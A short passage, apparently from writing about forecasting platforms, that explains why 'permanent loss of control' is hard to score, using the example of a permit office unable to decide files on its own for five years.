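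Permanent loss of control is very hard to score, because a failure to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that people never will. A platform would need a question with a deadline, such as whether the permit office will go five years without being able to decide files on its own. An office that went all five years without this ability might still recover in the sixth.
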